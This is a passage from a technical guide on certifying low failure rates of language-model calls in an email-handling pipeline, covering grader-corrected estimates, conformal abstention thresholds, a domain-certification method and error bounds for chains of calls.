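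The correction can return a negative failure rate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether two points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. It wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, or 3.2%. Whenever the flagged rate in the main data fell below 3.2%, the correction gave a negative estimate, which the researchers replaced with zero. But 3 errors in 94 are compatible with a false-flag rate from about 0.7% to 9%, so a zero estimate is weak evidence that similar pairs are absent.

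### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need s or f. The shop has the model grade every email, picks a random part of them for a person to grade as well, and uses that part to measure the model's average error:

p̂ = q_N + (1/n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − gⱼ)

Here q_N is the fraction flagged among the N emails that only the model graded. For each of the n emails that both a person and the model graded, y is 1 if the person found a failure and g is 1 if the model flagged it. The estimate is correct on average however bad the model is, because the second term cancels the model's average error.

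Suppose the model flags 3.0% of 10,000 emails as failures. In 500 other emails, it flags 16, and a person finds 6 failures, 5 of them among the 16. The correction is (6 − 16)/500, or −2 percentage points, so the estimated failure rate is 1.0%, with a standard error of 0.71 points. The person's labels alone would have given 6/500, or 1.2%, with a standard error of 0.49 points, so adding the model made the estimate less precise.

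A refined version called PPI++ gives the model's grades a weight λ:

p̂ = ȳ + λ·(q_N − q_n)

In this formula, ȳ is the failure rate in the hand-graded part, and q_n is the share of that part that the model flagged. A weight of 1 gives the original estimator, and a weight of 0 leaves out the model's grades. In the example, the best weight is about 0.3, which gives an estimate of 1.14% with a standard error of 0.42 percentage points. About 660 hand labels would give the same precision without a model.

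With the best weight and unlimited model grading, the fraction of hand labels saved is ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the model's grades and the person's. False flags lower this correlation much more when failures are rare. At p = 0.1%, the grader that catches every failure but flags 1% of correct replies has a ρ² of only 0.09, so it saves 9% of the hand labels. The grader that misses 30% of failures but never flags a correct reply has a ρ² of 0.70, so it saves 70%.

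These savings apply to the precision of an estimate, but a certificate is harder to get, as with importance sampling. If the shop assumes nothing about s, every failure could be among the unflagged replies, and only hand labels can rule that out. If a person checks 500 unflagged replies and finds no failures, the shop can claim that at most 0.6% of unflagged replies are wrong, no matter how many others the model has graded. A bound of 0.1% still takes about 3,000 hand labels.

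### How much a grader can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased method using the same random samples of yes-or-no grades is more precise than the optimally weighted estimator. It also proves that ρ² is at most one half if the grader is right at least half the time but is no more accurate than the tested model. Such a grader can at best halve the number of hand labels needed for a given precision.

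If a call is correct on 99% of emails, a grader that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, but its grades contain no information. A useful grader has to find real failures without adding many false flags, and its overall agreement with people doesn't show whether it does.

If the grader makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the tested model, the limit on how much it can reduce hand labelling rises to a factor of 2/ε. To cut hand labelling tenfold, the grader can therefore make at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model. If the model fails on 0.1% of emails, the grader can be wrong on at most one email in 5,000.

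Dorner and colleagues measured the possible savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot replies. With yes-or-no grades, the factor stayed below two except when the strongest models of the time graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the grader's probabilities instead helped somewhat, bringing the factor slightly above two for one more model. The limit depends on how the grader compares with the component, so newer graders don't remove it. A team that runs a cheap model and grades it with an expensive one can save more than a team that already uses the best model for the task.

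*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested whether model graders could reproduce workers' ratings of AI in their occupations. The graders' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Adding these scores to the workers' ratings typically made estimates no more precise, so it didn't reduce the number of workers' ratings needed.

### Tests of the corrected bounds

Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that caught 70% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of correct ones. With 1,000 model-graded answers and 200 hand labels, their 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at all 21 accuracy levels. Intervals from the uncorrected grades almost never contained it at all but a few levels. However, 100 of the 200 hand-labeled answers were wrong, and it would take about 100,000 runs to get that many wrong answers from a component with a 0.1% failure rate.

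They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' replies. The intervals again contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven graders would have beaten using the same hand labels directly for the test, although GPT-4.1-mini would have on an easier benchmark. For a component that fails on 1% of emails, their formula requires a grader that errs on less than about 0.96% of the correct replies and of the wrong ones.

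Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that even the original prediction-powered estimator has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, unless the grader is perfect. On three sets of 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena comparisons with 10% hand labels, PPI++ gave 90% intervals that were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which covers most of the possible range. In several cases, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true rate. The simulations covered only rates from 10% to 90%, so they provide no evidence about rare failures.

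A certificate asks a narrower question, namely whether the failure rate is below a limit α. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, answer it in three steps:

1. Estimate s and f from a small hand-labelled set.
2. Calculate the flagged rate that a component exactly at the limit would produce, which is f + (s − f)·α.
3. Certify the component only if its flagged rate is lower than this by at least 1.645 standard errors, where the standard error includes the uncertainty in s and f.

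In simulations with 100 hand labels, 10,000 model grades and a limit of 25%, the test wrongly certified bad components in about 5% of cases, as intended. It also kept to this level on data sets of toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe replies. It certified good components more often than a test using hand labels alone if the grader was accurate, but less often if the grader was poor. Variants of prediction-powered inference usually did better still.

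Feng and colleagues call their error control a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem allows an additional error that shrinks with the square root of the number of hand-labelled failures. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 1,000 hand labels contain about one failure, so the additional error may be large. They acknowledge that their normal approximation may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggest using exact Clopper–Pearson bounds in future work.

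Their condition for beating hand labels is also strict. Suppose the shop wants to certify a limit of 0.1% for a component that actually fails on 0.05% of emails. Even a grader that catches every failure would need a false-flag rate below 0.05%. Lee and colleagues' formula likewise requires the grader to err less often than the component.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) derives rules of thumb from simulations with small samples: a model grader is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor if it is below 0.2. By that standard, the grader with 1% false flags and a ρ² of 0.09 is too poor for certifying a failure rate of 0.1%, although it agrees with a person on 99% of emails. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 hand labels. That is enough for comparing average scores but not for certifying rare failures, because even if none of the 15 is a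 failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 18%.

### Graders that are worse on some classes

A grader's s and f may differ between input classes and between the models it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used two graders to mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows s − f, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses.

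| Subject | Grader | Gemma 3's answers | Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the uncorrected grades showed it about 12 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the same s and f for both models, showed it 22 to 33 points behind, depending on the grader, and its 95% intervals excluded zero. Correcting with the wrong s and f was therefore worse than not correcting. PPI++, using separate hand labels for each model, correctly showed Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated the gap at 13 to 15 points, and three of its four intervals did not contain the true gap.

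The shop would have the same problem if it measured f on typed emails, where it is 1%, and used that value for scans, where it is 3%. The corrected estimate for scans would then be about two percentage points too high. If the grader instead caught failures on scans only half as often as on typed emails, the estimate would be about half the true rate. A class-conditional guarantee therefore needs hand labels in every class. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes s and f in a maximum-likelihood estimate and lets them differ between groups of outputs, but someone still has to measure them in each group.

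The main attraction of the Rogan–Gladen correction is nevertheless that it can reuse old hand labels. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased when the failure rate changes between the hand-labelled set and the test, provided that s and f stay the same. Prediction-powered inference generally becomes biased in that case, so the shop would have to label new emails whenever its mail or its component changed. Fiedler's results are a good reason to label new emails even with the Rogan–Gladen correction.

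The grader's settings also matter. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini reversed 8% of its verdicts on pairs of replies when run at temperature 1. The shop should fix the grader's prompt, model version and settings, as it does for the component, and measure s and f again when any of them changes.

### Wrong answer keys and shared mistakes

Many tests compare replies with reference answers, some of which may be wrong. If 0.5% of the reference labels for call 1 are wrong, even a perfect component will seem to fail on 0.5% of emails. In 3,000 tests, that is about 15 apparent failures, so even a good component would almost certainly fail a zero-failure test. Checking every apparent failure by hand removes these false failures, but it misses emails on which the component and the reference label make the same mistake, because the test counts those as passes.

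Answer keys written by a model make this worse. Dorner and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions where every tested model correctly answers all the questions that the model that wrote the key gets right. They prove that the ranking is then exactly reversed, because a better model contradicts more of the key's mistakes. Real models don't fully meet this condition, but the ranking of ten leading models still changed considerably when the key consisted of answers from Llama-3-70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU.

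A grader can also miss the same errors the component makes, particularly if both use the same model. If call 2 misreads a blurred €19 as €190, the same model may misread it again when it grades the reply. Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that models rate their own outputs more favourably than those of others. The shop's bound will be too low if it measures s on errors that are easier to catch than call 2's real ones. If the grader catches 90% of planted errors but only 40% of real ones, the shop would calculate a bound of 0.11% from 3,000 unflagged replies, when the correct bound is 0.25%.

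Several graders can also share mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines ways to adjust for this, but the adaptive ones need about 100 trusted labels. To measure s for call 2, the shop should use call 2's own failures that a person found without the grader's help.

### Criteria that code can check

The best reply to these difficulties is a failure criterion that ordinary code can check exactly. Then s is 100%, f is 0, grading costs almost nothing, and the binomial bounds apply without correction. The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply either, because checking the answer is much easier than producing it. How far this is possible depends on the task:

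| Task | What code can check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data | Each value equals a recorded correct value | Whether the recorded value is right |
| Calculating | The result equals a fresh calculation | Whether it was the right thing to calculate |
| Applying a written policy | The decision matches one computed from fixed rules | Clauses that require judgement |
| Querying a database | The query returns the expected rows on test data | Data on which a wrong query would differ |
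| Writing a program | The program passes its tests | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Summarising or replying politely | Length, format and required facts | Most of what makes the text good |

Call 2 suits this approach. The shop can choose an order number and an amount, generate an email containing them, and check the reply against them. Nobody has to label anything, although the resulting bound covers only generated emails. For call 3, code can compute the correct decision if the policy consists entirely of fixed rules, but then the shop could use that code instead of a language model. Call 1 is the hardest, because deciding whether an email is mainly a complaint or a refund request takes judgement.

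A partial check can still help. The earlier check, that the extracted amount appears in the email, has f = 0 if every customer writes amounts in digits. But it misses some errors, so s is below 100% and the shop has to divide its bound by s.

Alternatively, the shop can certify only what the code checks exactly, such as "the extracted order number belongs to the sender's account". If a test of 3,000 real emails found no violations of that rule, it would support a 0.1% bound on the violation rate without any hand labels. But a customer with two orders could still get a refund for the wrong one, so the 0.1% bound would not apply to wrong extractions in general.

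## Can a call be made to meet a bound by refusing some inputs?

Suppose call 2 makes a mistake on 2% of emails, but the shop can accept only 1%. The shop can still use the call for most of its mail if it can tell which outputs are doubtful and send those emails to a person. This is abstention, also called selective prediction. The program gives every output a score, acts on the output if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise discards it. The shop chooses the threshold using calibration data, which are labelled emails it didn't use to develop the prompt.

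### What to use as a score

A score can be the probability that the model assigns to its answer, or the share of repeated runs that agree on it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates three tasks: learning a score that ranks right answers above wrong ones, converting it into a probability that matches observed frequencies, and setting the threshold. The shop can skip the second task, because the bound holds for any score if the shop sets the threshold on labelled emails by a valid method. With a poor score, the shop just has to refuse more emails.

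A confidence score isn't a reliable measure of how likely an output is to be correct, though. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested six open models on eight datasets. The models' average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. Kotte also measured how often a correct output scores higher than a wrong one, which would be 50% by chance. On seven of the datasets, the figure was 60–82% for a score based on agreement between repeated runs, but only 49–62% for one based on the probabilities of text fragments. On the eighth, which involved extracting data in a fixed format like call 2's, the probability-based score was better, at 82%.

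Checking for agreement between runs can miss rare failures. Kim and colleagues found models that repeated the same wrong calculation on nearly every run, and an error repeated this consistently gets a high agreement score.

### Two error rates

Abstention creates two error rates that are easy to confuse. Suppose the shop sets a very strict threshold, so that out of 10,000 emails the program answers only 100, and 30 of those answers are wrong. Then

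- P(answered and wrong) = 30/10,000 = 0.3%
- P(wrong | answered) = 30/100 = 30%

The first rate is the second multiplied by the share of emails answered, so a program can make the first arbitrarily small by answering fewer emails. The first rate determines how many automatic mistakes the shop has to clean up each month. The second matters more to a customer who has just received an automatic answer, because it measures how often such answers are wrong.

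Papers don't always make clear which of the two they bound. *IntroConformal* (2026) removes doubtful claims from a model's descriptions of images and counts a description with no claims left as error-free. If nine of ten descriptions ended up empty and every claim in the tenth were false, the average error by this count would be 10%.

### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction in the 1990s. It produces a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The split version, applied to the four labels of call 1, works as follows:

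1. Collect n labelled emails for calibration.
2. For each email, calculate how badly the correct label fits the model's output, for example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that label.
3. Sort these n values and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. Here α is the permitted miss rate. Call this value q.
4. For a new email, calculate the same value for each of the four labels and keep every label whose value is at most q.

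With 999 calibration emails and α = 1%, q is the 990th smallest value. If the new email comes from the same source as the calibration emails, the value of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore falls in the first 990 positions at least 99% of the time, and when it does, the set contains the correct label. This guarantee holds for any model, but a bad model's sets will often contain several labels.

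The shop can act when the set contains exactly one label and send the email to a person otherwise. The program then acts wrongly only if the correct label is missing from the set, so P(answered and wrong) is at most 1%. P(wrong | answered) can be much higher. If only one email in 20 produces a single label, up to 20% of the automatic labels could be wrong.

The 99% is also an average over possible calibration samples, so it is a weaker guarantee than a 95% confidence bound. With 999 emails and no tied values, the true miss rate is above 1% for nearly half of all calibration samples and above about 1.6% for one in twenty.

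### Conformal risk control

In 2022, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues extended this idea from missed labels to other losses. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration email i when the threshold is λ, and let B be the largest possible loss. Conformal risk control picks the loosest threshold for which

[ L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B ] / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B allows for the worst possible result on the next email. The method guarantees that the expected loss on that email is at most α, again averaged over calibration samples.

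Suppose the loss is 1 for an email that the program answers wrongly and 0 otherwise. With 999 calibration emails and a 1% limit, the shop loosens the threshold as far as it can while the program answers at most 9 of those emails wrongly. This again controls P(answered and wrong).

The theorem requires that loosening the threshold never lowers the loss on any email. The rate among answered emails doesn't satisfy this condition, as *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains. The requirement P(wrong | answered) ≤ α is equivalent to

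P(answered and wrong) − α · P(answered) ≤ 0.

In this form, every wrong answer adds 1 − α to a running total and every correct answer subtracts α. The total goes up and down as the threshold loosens.

A method called LEC nevertheless chose the loosest threshold at which this total was low enough on the calibration data. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case with independent samples in which that rule exceeds the error limit. When a method tests many thresholds, the loosest one that passes may have passed by luck.

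The replacement method starts from a threshold known to be safe by some margin and lets the shop loosen it only slightly. Suppose the limit is 10%, there are 999 calibration emails, and at the safe threshold the model answers half the mail with 4% errors. Under one of the method's two formulas, the new threshold can then admit up to 33 more of the calibration emails. With a limit of 1% and 0.4% errors, the same formula allows one more. The method is therefore of little use at the low error rates the shop wants.

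### Learn then Test

Learn then Test, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests the hypothesis that the error rate is too high at each candidate threshold, and permits a threshold only if the calibration data reject that hypothesis. The loss doesn't have to move in one direction as the threshold changes. For yes-or-no failures, the test amounts to checking whether the exact Clopper–Pearson bound for the answered emails is below the limit.

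Suppose the shop labels 2,000 emails for call 2 and fixes five thresholds before it looks at the results:

| Threshold | Emails answered | Wrong answers | 95% upper bound among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 0 | 0.50% |
| 0.97 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.63% |
| 0.95 | 1,300 | 5 | 0.81% |
| 0.90 | 1,600 | 11 | 1.14% |
| None | 2,000 | 40 | 2.6% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the observed error rate is 0.69%, but the data don't rule out a true rate above 1%. Someone who looked only at observed rates would choose this threshold. Thresholds tuned this way can work well, but they have no guarantee. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds on held-out data and states that it does not claim conformal validity for them.

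Testing several thresholds raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. One solution is to test them from strictest to loosest and stop at the first failure. The shop then makes a false claim only if the first unsafe threshold on the list passes, which happens at most 5% of the time with a 95% bound. Here 0.90 fails, so the shop uses 0.95, answers 65% of its emails, and claims an error rate of at most 1% among them.

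*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) instead uses a Bonferroni correction over a fixed list of thresholds. With five thresholds, each bound must hold with 99% confidence. The bound at a threshold of 0.95 then rises to just over 1%, so the shop has to use 0.97 and refuse half its mail. A third solution is to choose one threshold on development data and test only it on fresh data, which needs no correction.

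The three methods differ in what they promise and in how many labels they need at the very least:

| Method | What is at most 1% | Kind of guarantee | Assumption | Fewest labels for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Chance that the set misses the correct label | Average over calibration samples | Exchangeable emails | 99 |
| Conformal risk control | Expected loss, such as "answered and wrong" | Average over calibration samples | Exchangeable emails and a loss that never falls as the threshold loosens | 99 |
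| Learn then Test | Any average loss, including the error rate among answered emails | 95% confidence in the chosen threshold | Independent emails from one profile | 299 answered emails |

Only Learn then Test gives a bound in the standard form the shop uses elsewhere. The names are confusing because Kotte and several others call this kind of test conformal risk control.

### Choosing a prompt with a guarantee

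*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) introduced the use of such a test to choose among prompts instead of thresholds. The method calculates an upper bound on the loss of each candidate prompt from the same labelled inputs, and returns the prompts whose bounds are below the limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the returned prompts meet the limit. The user can then pick the most helpful of them on the same data, and no input has to be refused.

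If the shop has five versions of the prompt for call 2, it can test each at 99% confidence. A version must then make no errors on 459 emails to pass a 1% limit, compared with 299 for a single prompt. The shop can use the same 459 emails to test all five versions.

Zollo and colleagues can also bound quantities other than the average. In one experiment, they wanted a chatbot whose toxicity score stayed at or below 0.05 on 92.5% of queries, with 95% confidence. They tested 20 prompts on 3,500 queries. The prompt with the highest average helpfulness missed this target on separate test data, but the most helpful of the certified prompts met it. The guarantee still allows up to 7.5% of replies to have any level of toxicity, and they stress that such bounds guarantee nothing to an individual user.

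They also adapted the bounds to a change in the mix of queries, using about 40,000 scored queries from the old mix and 39,000 unscored ones from the new. This works only if any given query has the same distribution of losses in both mixes. The adapted bound on the median toxicity score was 0.0154, while the observed median was 0.0008. The unadapted bound was false because it was slightly below the observed value.

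### How much mail the shop has to refuse

Abstention has a minimum price that no score can avoid. Let μ be the error rate when the program answers everything and α the limit for answered emails. Even with a perfect score, which refuses only outputs that are wrong, the refused share must be at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α).

If call 2 misreads 5% of scans and the limit is 1%, it must refuse at least about 4% of all scans, even if it refuses only those it would misread. Out of 10,000 scans, it would misread 500, and refusing 404 of those leaves 96 errors among 9,596 answers, which is 1.0%. A real score also rejects many correct answers, so the actual refusal rate is higher. Kotte points out that a team can calculate this minimum before calibrating anything, and may find that the target isn't worth pursuing.

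In Kotte's experiments, refusing some inputs often did not make a call meet the error limit. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error limit, with limits between 5% and 20% and 90% confidence. Only 51 to 80 of them, depending on the statistical bound, had any threshold that passed. The extraction task, with an average error of 3%, passed without refusing anything, while the hardest set of questions, with an error rate of 80%, never passed. The certificates that Kotte did obtain were reliable, with at most one in 261 failing on the test data across five random splits of the data.

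Better models have a lower μ, so they can refuse fewer inputs, and models newer than Kotte's would pass more often. But the shop wants limits of 1% or 0.1%, and none of these experiments tested a limit below 5%.

A call can also give a less specific answer instead of refusing outright. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) replaces doubtful details with more general statements, and sets the confidence threshold on calibration data in a similar way. In the shop, call 2 could return just the order number when only the amount is doubtful, leaving less for a person to do.

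### When live mail breaks the assumptions

Data are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one operational profile are exchangeable, and so are emails drawn at random from an archive without replacement. For the shop, the assumption means that nobody could tell from content alone which email in the combined pile is the new one.

This assumption can fail in ordinary use. After Christmas, many more customers write about gifts. A supplier's update to the model changes the scores, even if the emails stay the same. Abstention can also change the mail, because a customer who has to wait for a person may send the request again in different words, or learn which wording gets an instant answer.

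Kotte tested fixed thresholds under such changes. When the calibration and test data came from earlier and later parts of the same dataset, error rates exceeded the limit in 15 of 25 cases. When the threshold was set on one dataset and tested on another, error rates exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. The second test was severe because in all 16 cases the limit was 10% and the error rate without abstention was at least 40%.

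Changing the prompt can make a threshold fail as badly as changing the mail can. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set a threshold for one prompt with a 10% error limit and kept it when they switched to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The error rate among answered questions rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new threshold brought it down to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%. The shop therefore has to reset the threshold for every new component, and it needs a way to detect when the mail has drifted.

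### Separate thresholds for each class

One threshold for all mail gives only a marginal guarantee. If the shop calibrates a threshold on scans alone and uses it only for scans, the guarantee holds for scans. This works with any of the three methods.

Salem and colleagues measured how many questions go unanswered when a model refuses inputs to meet a bound. They gave three small models about 1,170 multiple-choice science questions and set the limit at 10% errors among answered questions, with 95% confidence. One method used a single threshold. The other sorted questions into easy, medium and hard, gave each class its own threshold, and then applied an overall threshold to the questions still unanswered. The table shows averages over 500 random splits of the data.

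| Model | Error when answering everything | One threshold: error | One threshold: answered | Class thresholds: error | Class thresholds: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 7.0% | 85% | 1.8% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 6.7% | 70% | 2.0% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.3% | 5.4% | 29% | 2.5% | 8% |

With the class thresholds, the error was far below the permitted 10%, so the models refused many questions that they could have answered within the limit. The method is this cautious because it corrects for testing several classes, and because the overall threshold has to work for the remaining questions, which are harder than average.

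The single threshold exceeded the limit in 9–11% of the splits, although the method should allow only 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to small calibration samples, but that is doubtful because the Clopper–Pearson bound holds for samples of any size. A more likely cause seems to be that they tried 100 thresholds and picked the loosest one that passed, without correcting for the number tried. Random variation in the test half probably contributed too.

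Separate thresholds helped when the mix of questions changed. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a mix that was half hard. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials for Qwen and 32% for Llama, while with separate thresholds it never did. The model's own confidence defined these classes, which made this result more likely because a shift towards hard questions was then also a shift towards low scores. When another model's scores defined the classes, the single threshold still failed in 31–36% of trials for these two models, and separate thresholds failed in 2%.

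The main burden for the shop is labelling, especially for the classes that most need their own threshold. Only answered emails count towards the bound, so if the program answers a share a of the emails in a class, that class needs at least 299/a labels for a 1% limit at 95% confidence. Typed emails need 315 labels if the program answers 95% of them. Scans need 748 if it answers only 40%, and the shop receives just 20 scans a day. Correcting for three classes raises the figure for scans to 1,020, or 51 days of mail.

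With many classes, the method can refuse almost every question. On a harder test with 57 subjects, Salem and colleagues' models answered fewer than 2% of the questions under the same 10% limit.

### Why no method can protect every single email

Making the classes ever smaller doesn't let conformal methods give each email its own useful guarantee without assumptions about the data. Vovk showed this in 2012, and Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès, Aaditya Ramdas and Ryan Tibshirani extended the result in 2021.

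The same reasoning applies to abstention. If an email is unusual enough, the calibration data almost certainly don't contain it. The data would then look the same whether the call always gets that email right or always gets it wrong, so the method would treat the email the same way in either case. To guarantee P(answered and wrong) ≤ 1% for an email that the call always gets wrong, the method can answer it at most 1% of the time. It must therefore answer the email just as rarely even if the call always gets it right. Almost every long email is unique, so the method would have to refuse about 99% of the mail, including emails that the call always gets right.

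The shop can protect every sufficiently large group by using a much stricter marginal guarantee. Suppose it wants a miss rate of at most 1% in every group that makes up at least 5% of its mail. A marginal guarantee of 0.05% achieves this, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would make up only 1% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method that works for all distributions can do much better. With split conformal prediction, the stricter guarantee raises the minimum number of labelled examples from 99 to 1,999 and makes the sets of labels much larger.

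In 2023, Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Candès proposed a middle ground, a method that guarantees the miss rate within each group of emails the shop lists in advance. The groups may overlap, so a French email with a scanned receipt can belong to both "French" and "scans". The method replaces the single cut-off q with one that depends on the email's groups, and fits it using the calibration emails and the new email together. The guarantee is still an average over calibration samples, and it covers only the listed groups, so emails about gift cards have no guarantee of their own unless the shop lists them as a group.

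### Domain certification

None of these guarantees protects against a fraudster who chooses his emails, because each averages over a profile. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that holds for every possible input, but for a narrower failure, in which a chatbot produces text outside its intended subject.

Their algorithm, VALID, combines a large model L with a much smaller guide model G. They train G only on text about the intended subject, and G never sees the user's input. For an input x, VALID does the following:

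1. L generates a reply y, which is N text fragments long.
2. VALID compares L(y | x), the probability that L gave to this reply, with G(y), the probability that G gives to the same text.
3. If L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) times G(y), where k is a setting, the program returns the reply.
4. Otherwise it discards the reply and tries again, up to T attempts in total. If all of them fail, it abstains.

The bound takes two steps to prove. In one attempt, the program can return y only if L generates it, which happens with probability L(y | x), and only if y passes the comparison, in which case L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). Adding up the T attempts gives

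P(program returns y | x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The input x doesn't appear on the right side of the bound, so no wording of the input can raise this limit. An attacker may find an input that makes L give a forbidden reply a probability near 1, but the reply then fails the comparison because G still gives it a very low probability.

Suppose a reply has 20 fragments, k = 5 and T = 1, so that 2^(kN) is about 10³⁰. If G gives an off-topic reply an average probability of 1 in 1,000 per fragment, G(y) is 10⁻⁶⁰ and the bound is about 10⁻³⁰. If G gives an on-topic reply an average probability of 1 in 20 per fragment, G(y) is about 10⁻²⁶ and the bound is above 1, so it has no effect.

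Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. With k set so that the program refused 10% of on-topic texts, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the off-topic texts in each test. On a medical benchmark, the unrestricted model answered 73.4% of questions correctly. Requiring a bound of 10⁻⁵ on every off-topic reply in the test set reduced the score to 66.7%, and requiring 10⁻¹⁰ reduced it to 47.7%, because the program refused more correct answers.

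The bound limits the probability of each reply separately, but there are so many possible off-topic replies that their total probability could be large even if each one's is below 10⁻¹⁰. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can add up the bounds over all forbidden texts, so they check a finite sample. They suggest that a system with ten requests a second needs a bound of about 10⁻⁹ if its owner can tolerate one reply from that sample per year. At that rate, the system handles about 315 million requests a year, so any one reply would be expected at most about 0.3 times a year. If the sample contains thousands of replies, though, they could still appear many times in total.

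The same construction can't bound wrong answers. In call 3, "approve" and "refuse" are both ordinary replies, so G gives both a high probability and VALID accepts both. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year", which is fine if the question was about tax returns but wrong if it was about showers. To tell these cases apart, G would have to take the question as input. Its probabilities would then depend on text that the attacker controls, and the bound would no longer hold for every input.

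## What bound holds for a chain of calls?

The shop's answer to a customer's refund request depends on three calls. Suppose the shop knows that call 1 fails on 1% of emails, call 2 on 2% and call 3 on 0.5%. It still has to work out how often the chain fails.

Here a chain fails if at least one of its calls fails that call's own criterion. This is slightly stricter than counting wrong final answers, because some errors don't change the final answer. For example, if call 2 misreads €19 as €190 but the customer has missed the return deadline, call 3 refuses the refund either way and the customer gets the right answer.

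### The product, the union bound and the best case

Let p₁, …, p_m be the failure probabilities of m calls that must all succeed. If the calls fail independently of each other, their success probabilities multiply:

P(chain fails) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_m)

Without any assumption about how the failures are related, the union bound still holds:

P(chain fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_m

The chain reaches this limit when no two calls fail on the same email. In the best case, the failures overlap completely and the chain fails only as often as its worst call.

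| | Refund chain | Ten calls at 1% each | Four calls at 25% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 2% | 1% | 25% |
| Independent failures | 3.47% | 9.6% | 68% |
| Union bound | 3.5% | 10% | 100% |

The best case and the union bound are called the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Both can occur, so narrowing the range requires more information than the individual failure rates. The last column shows the main weakness of the union bound, which is that it no longer rules out a chain that always fails once the average failure rate reaches 1/m.

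At the low error rates the shop wants, assuming that calls are independent barely lowers the bound. For the refund chain, the bound falls from 3.5% to 3.47%, which is too small a difference to justify arguing about whether the calls are independent.

### Correlated failures

Calls in a chain often fail on the same inputs. Suppose 5% of emails are confusing, and that calls 1 and 2 each fail on 20% of those, independently, and on no others. Each call then has a failure rate of 1%, so the product formula gives a failure rate of 1.99% for the chain. The actual rate is 5% × (1 − 0.8²), or 1.8%, because both calls fail on the same email more often than the formula assumes, and each such email counts only once.

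For two calls, Bhardwaj and colleagues give the exact difference:

P(both succeed) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + Cov(success of call 1, success of call 2)

If the covariance between the steps' successes is positive, the product of their success rates understates the chain's reliability. In an experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues with two-step handoffs, when both agents ran the same model, both succeeded on 59.7% of tasks, while the product of their success rates was 38.1%. Bhardwaj and colleagues also warn that multiplying reliabilities can make a system look too safe, but this applies to a system with a backup, which fails only if both components fail.

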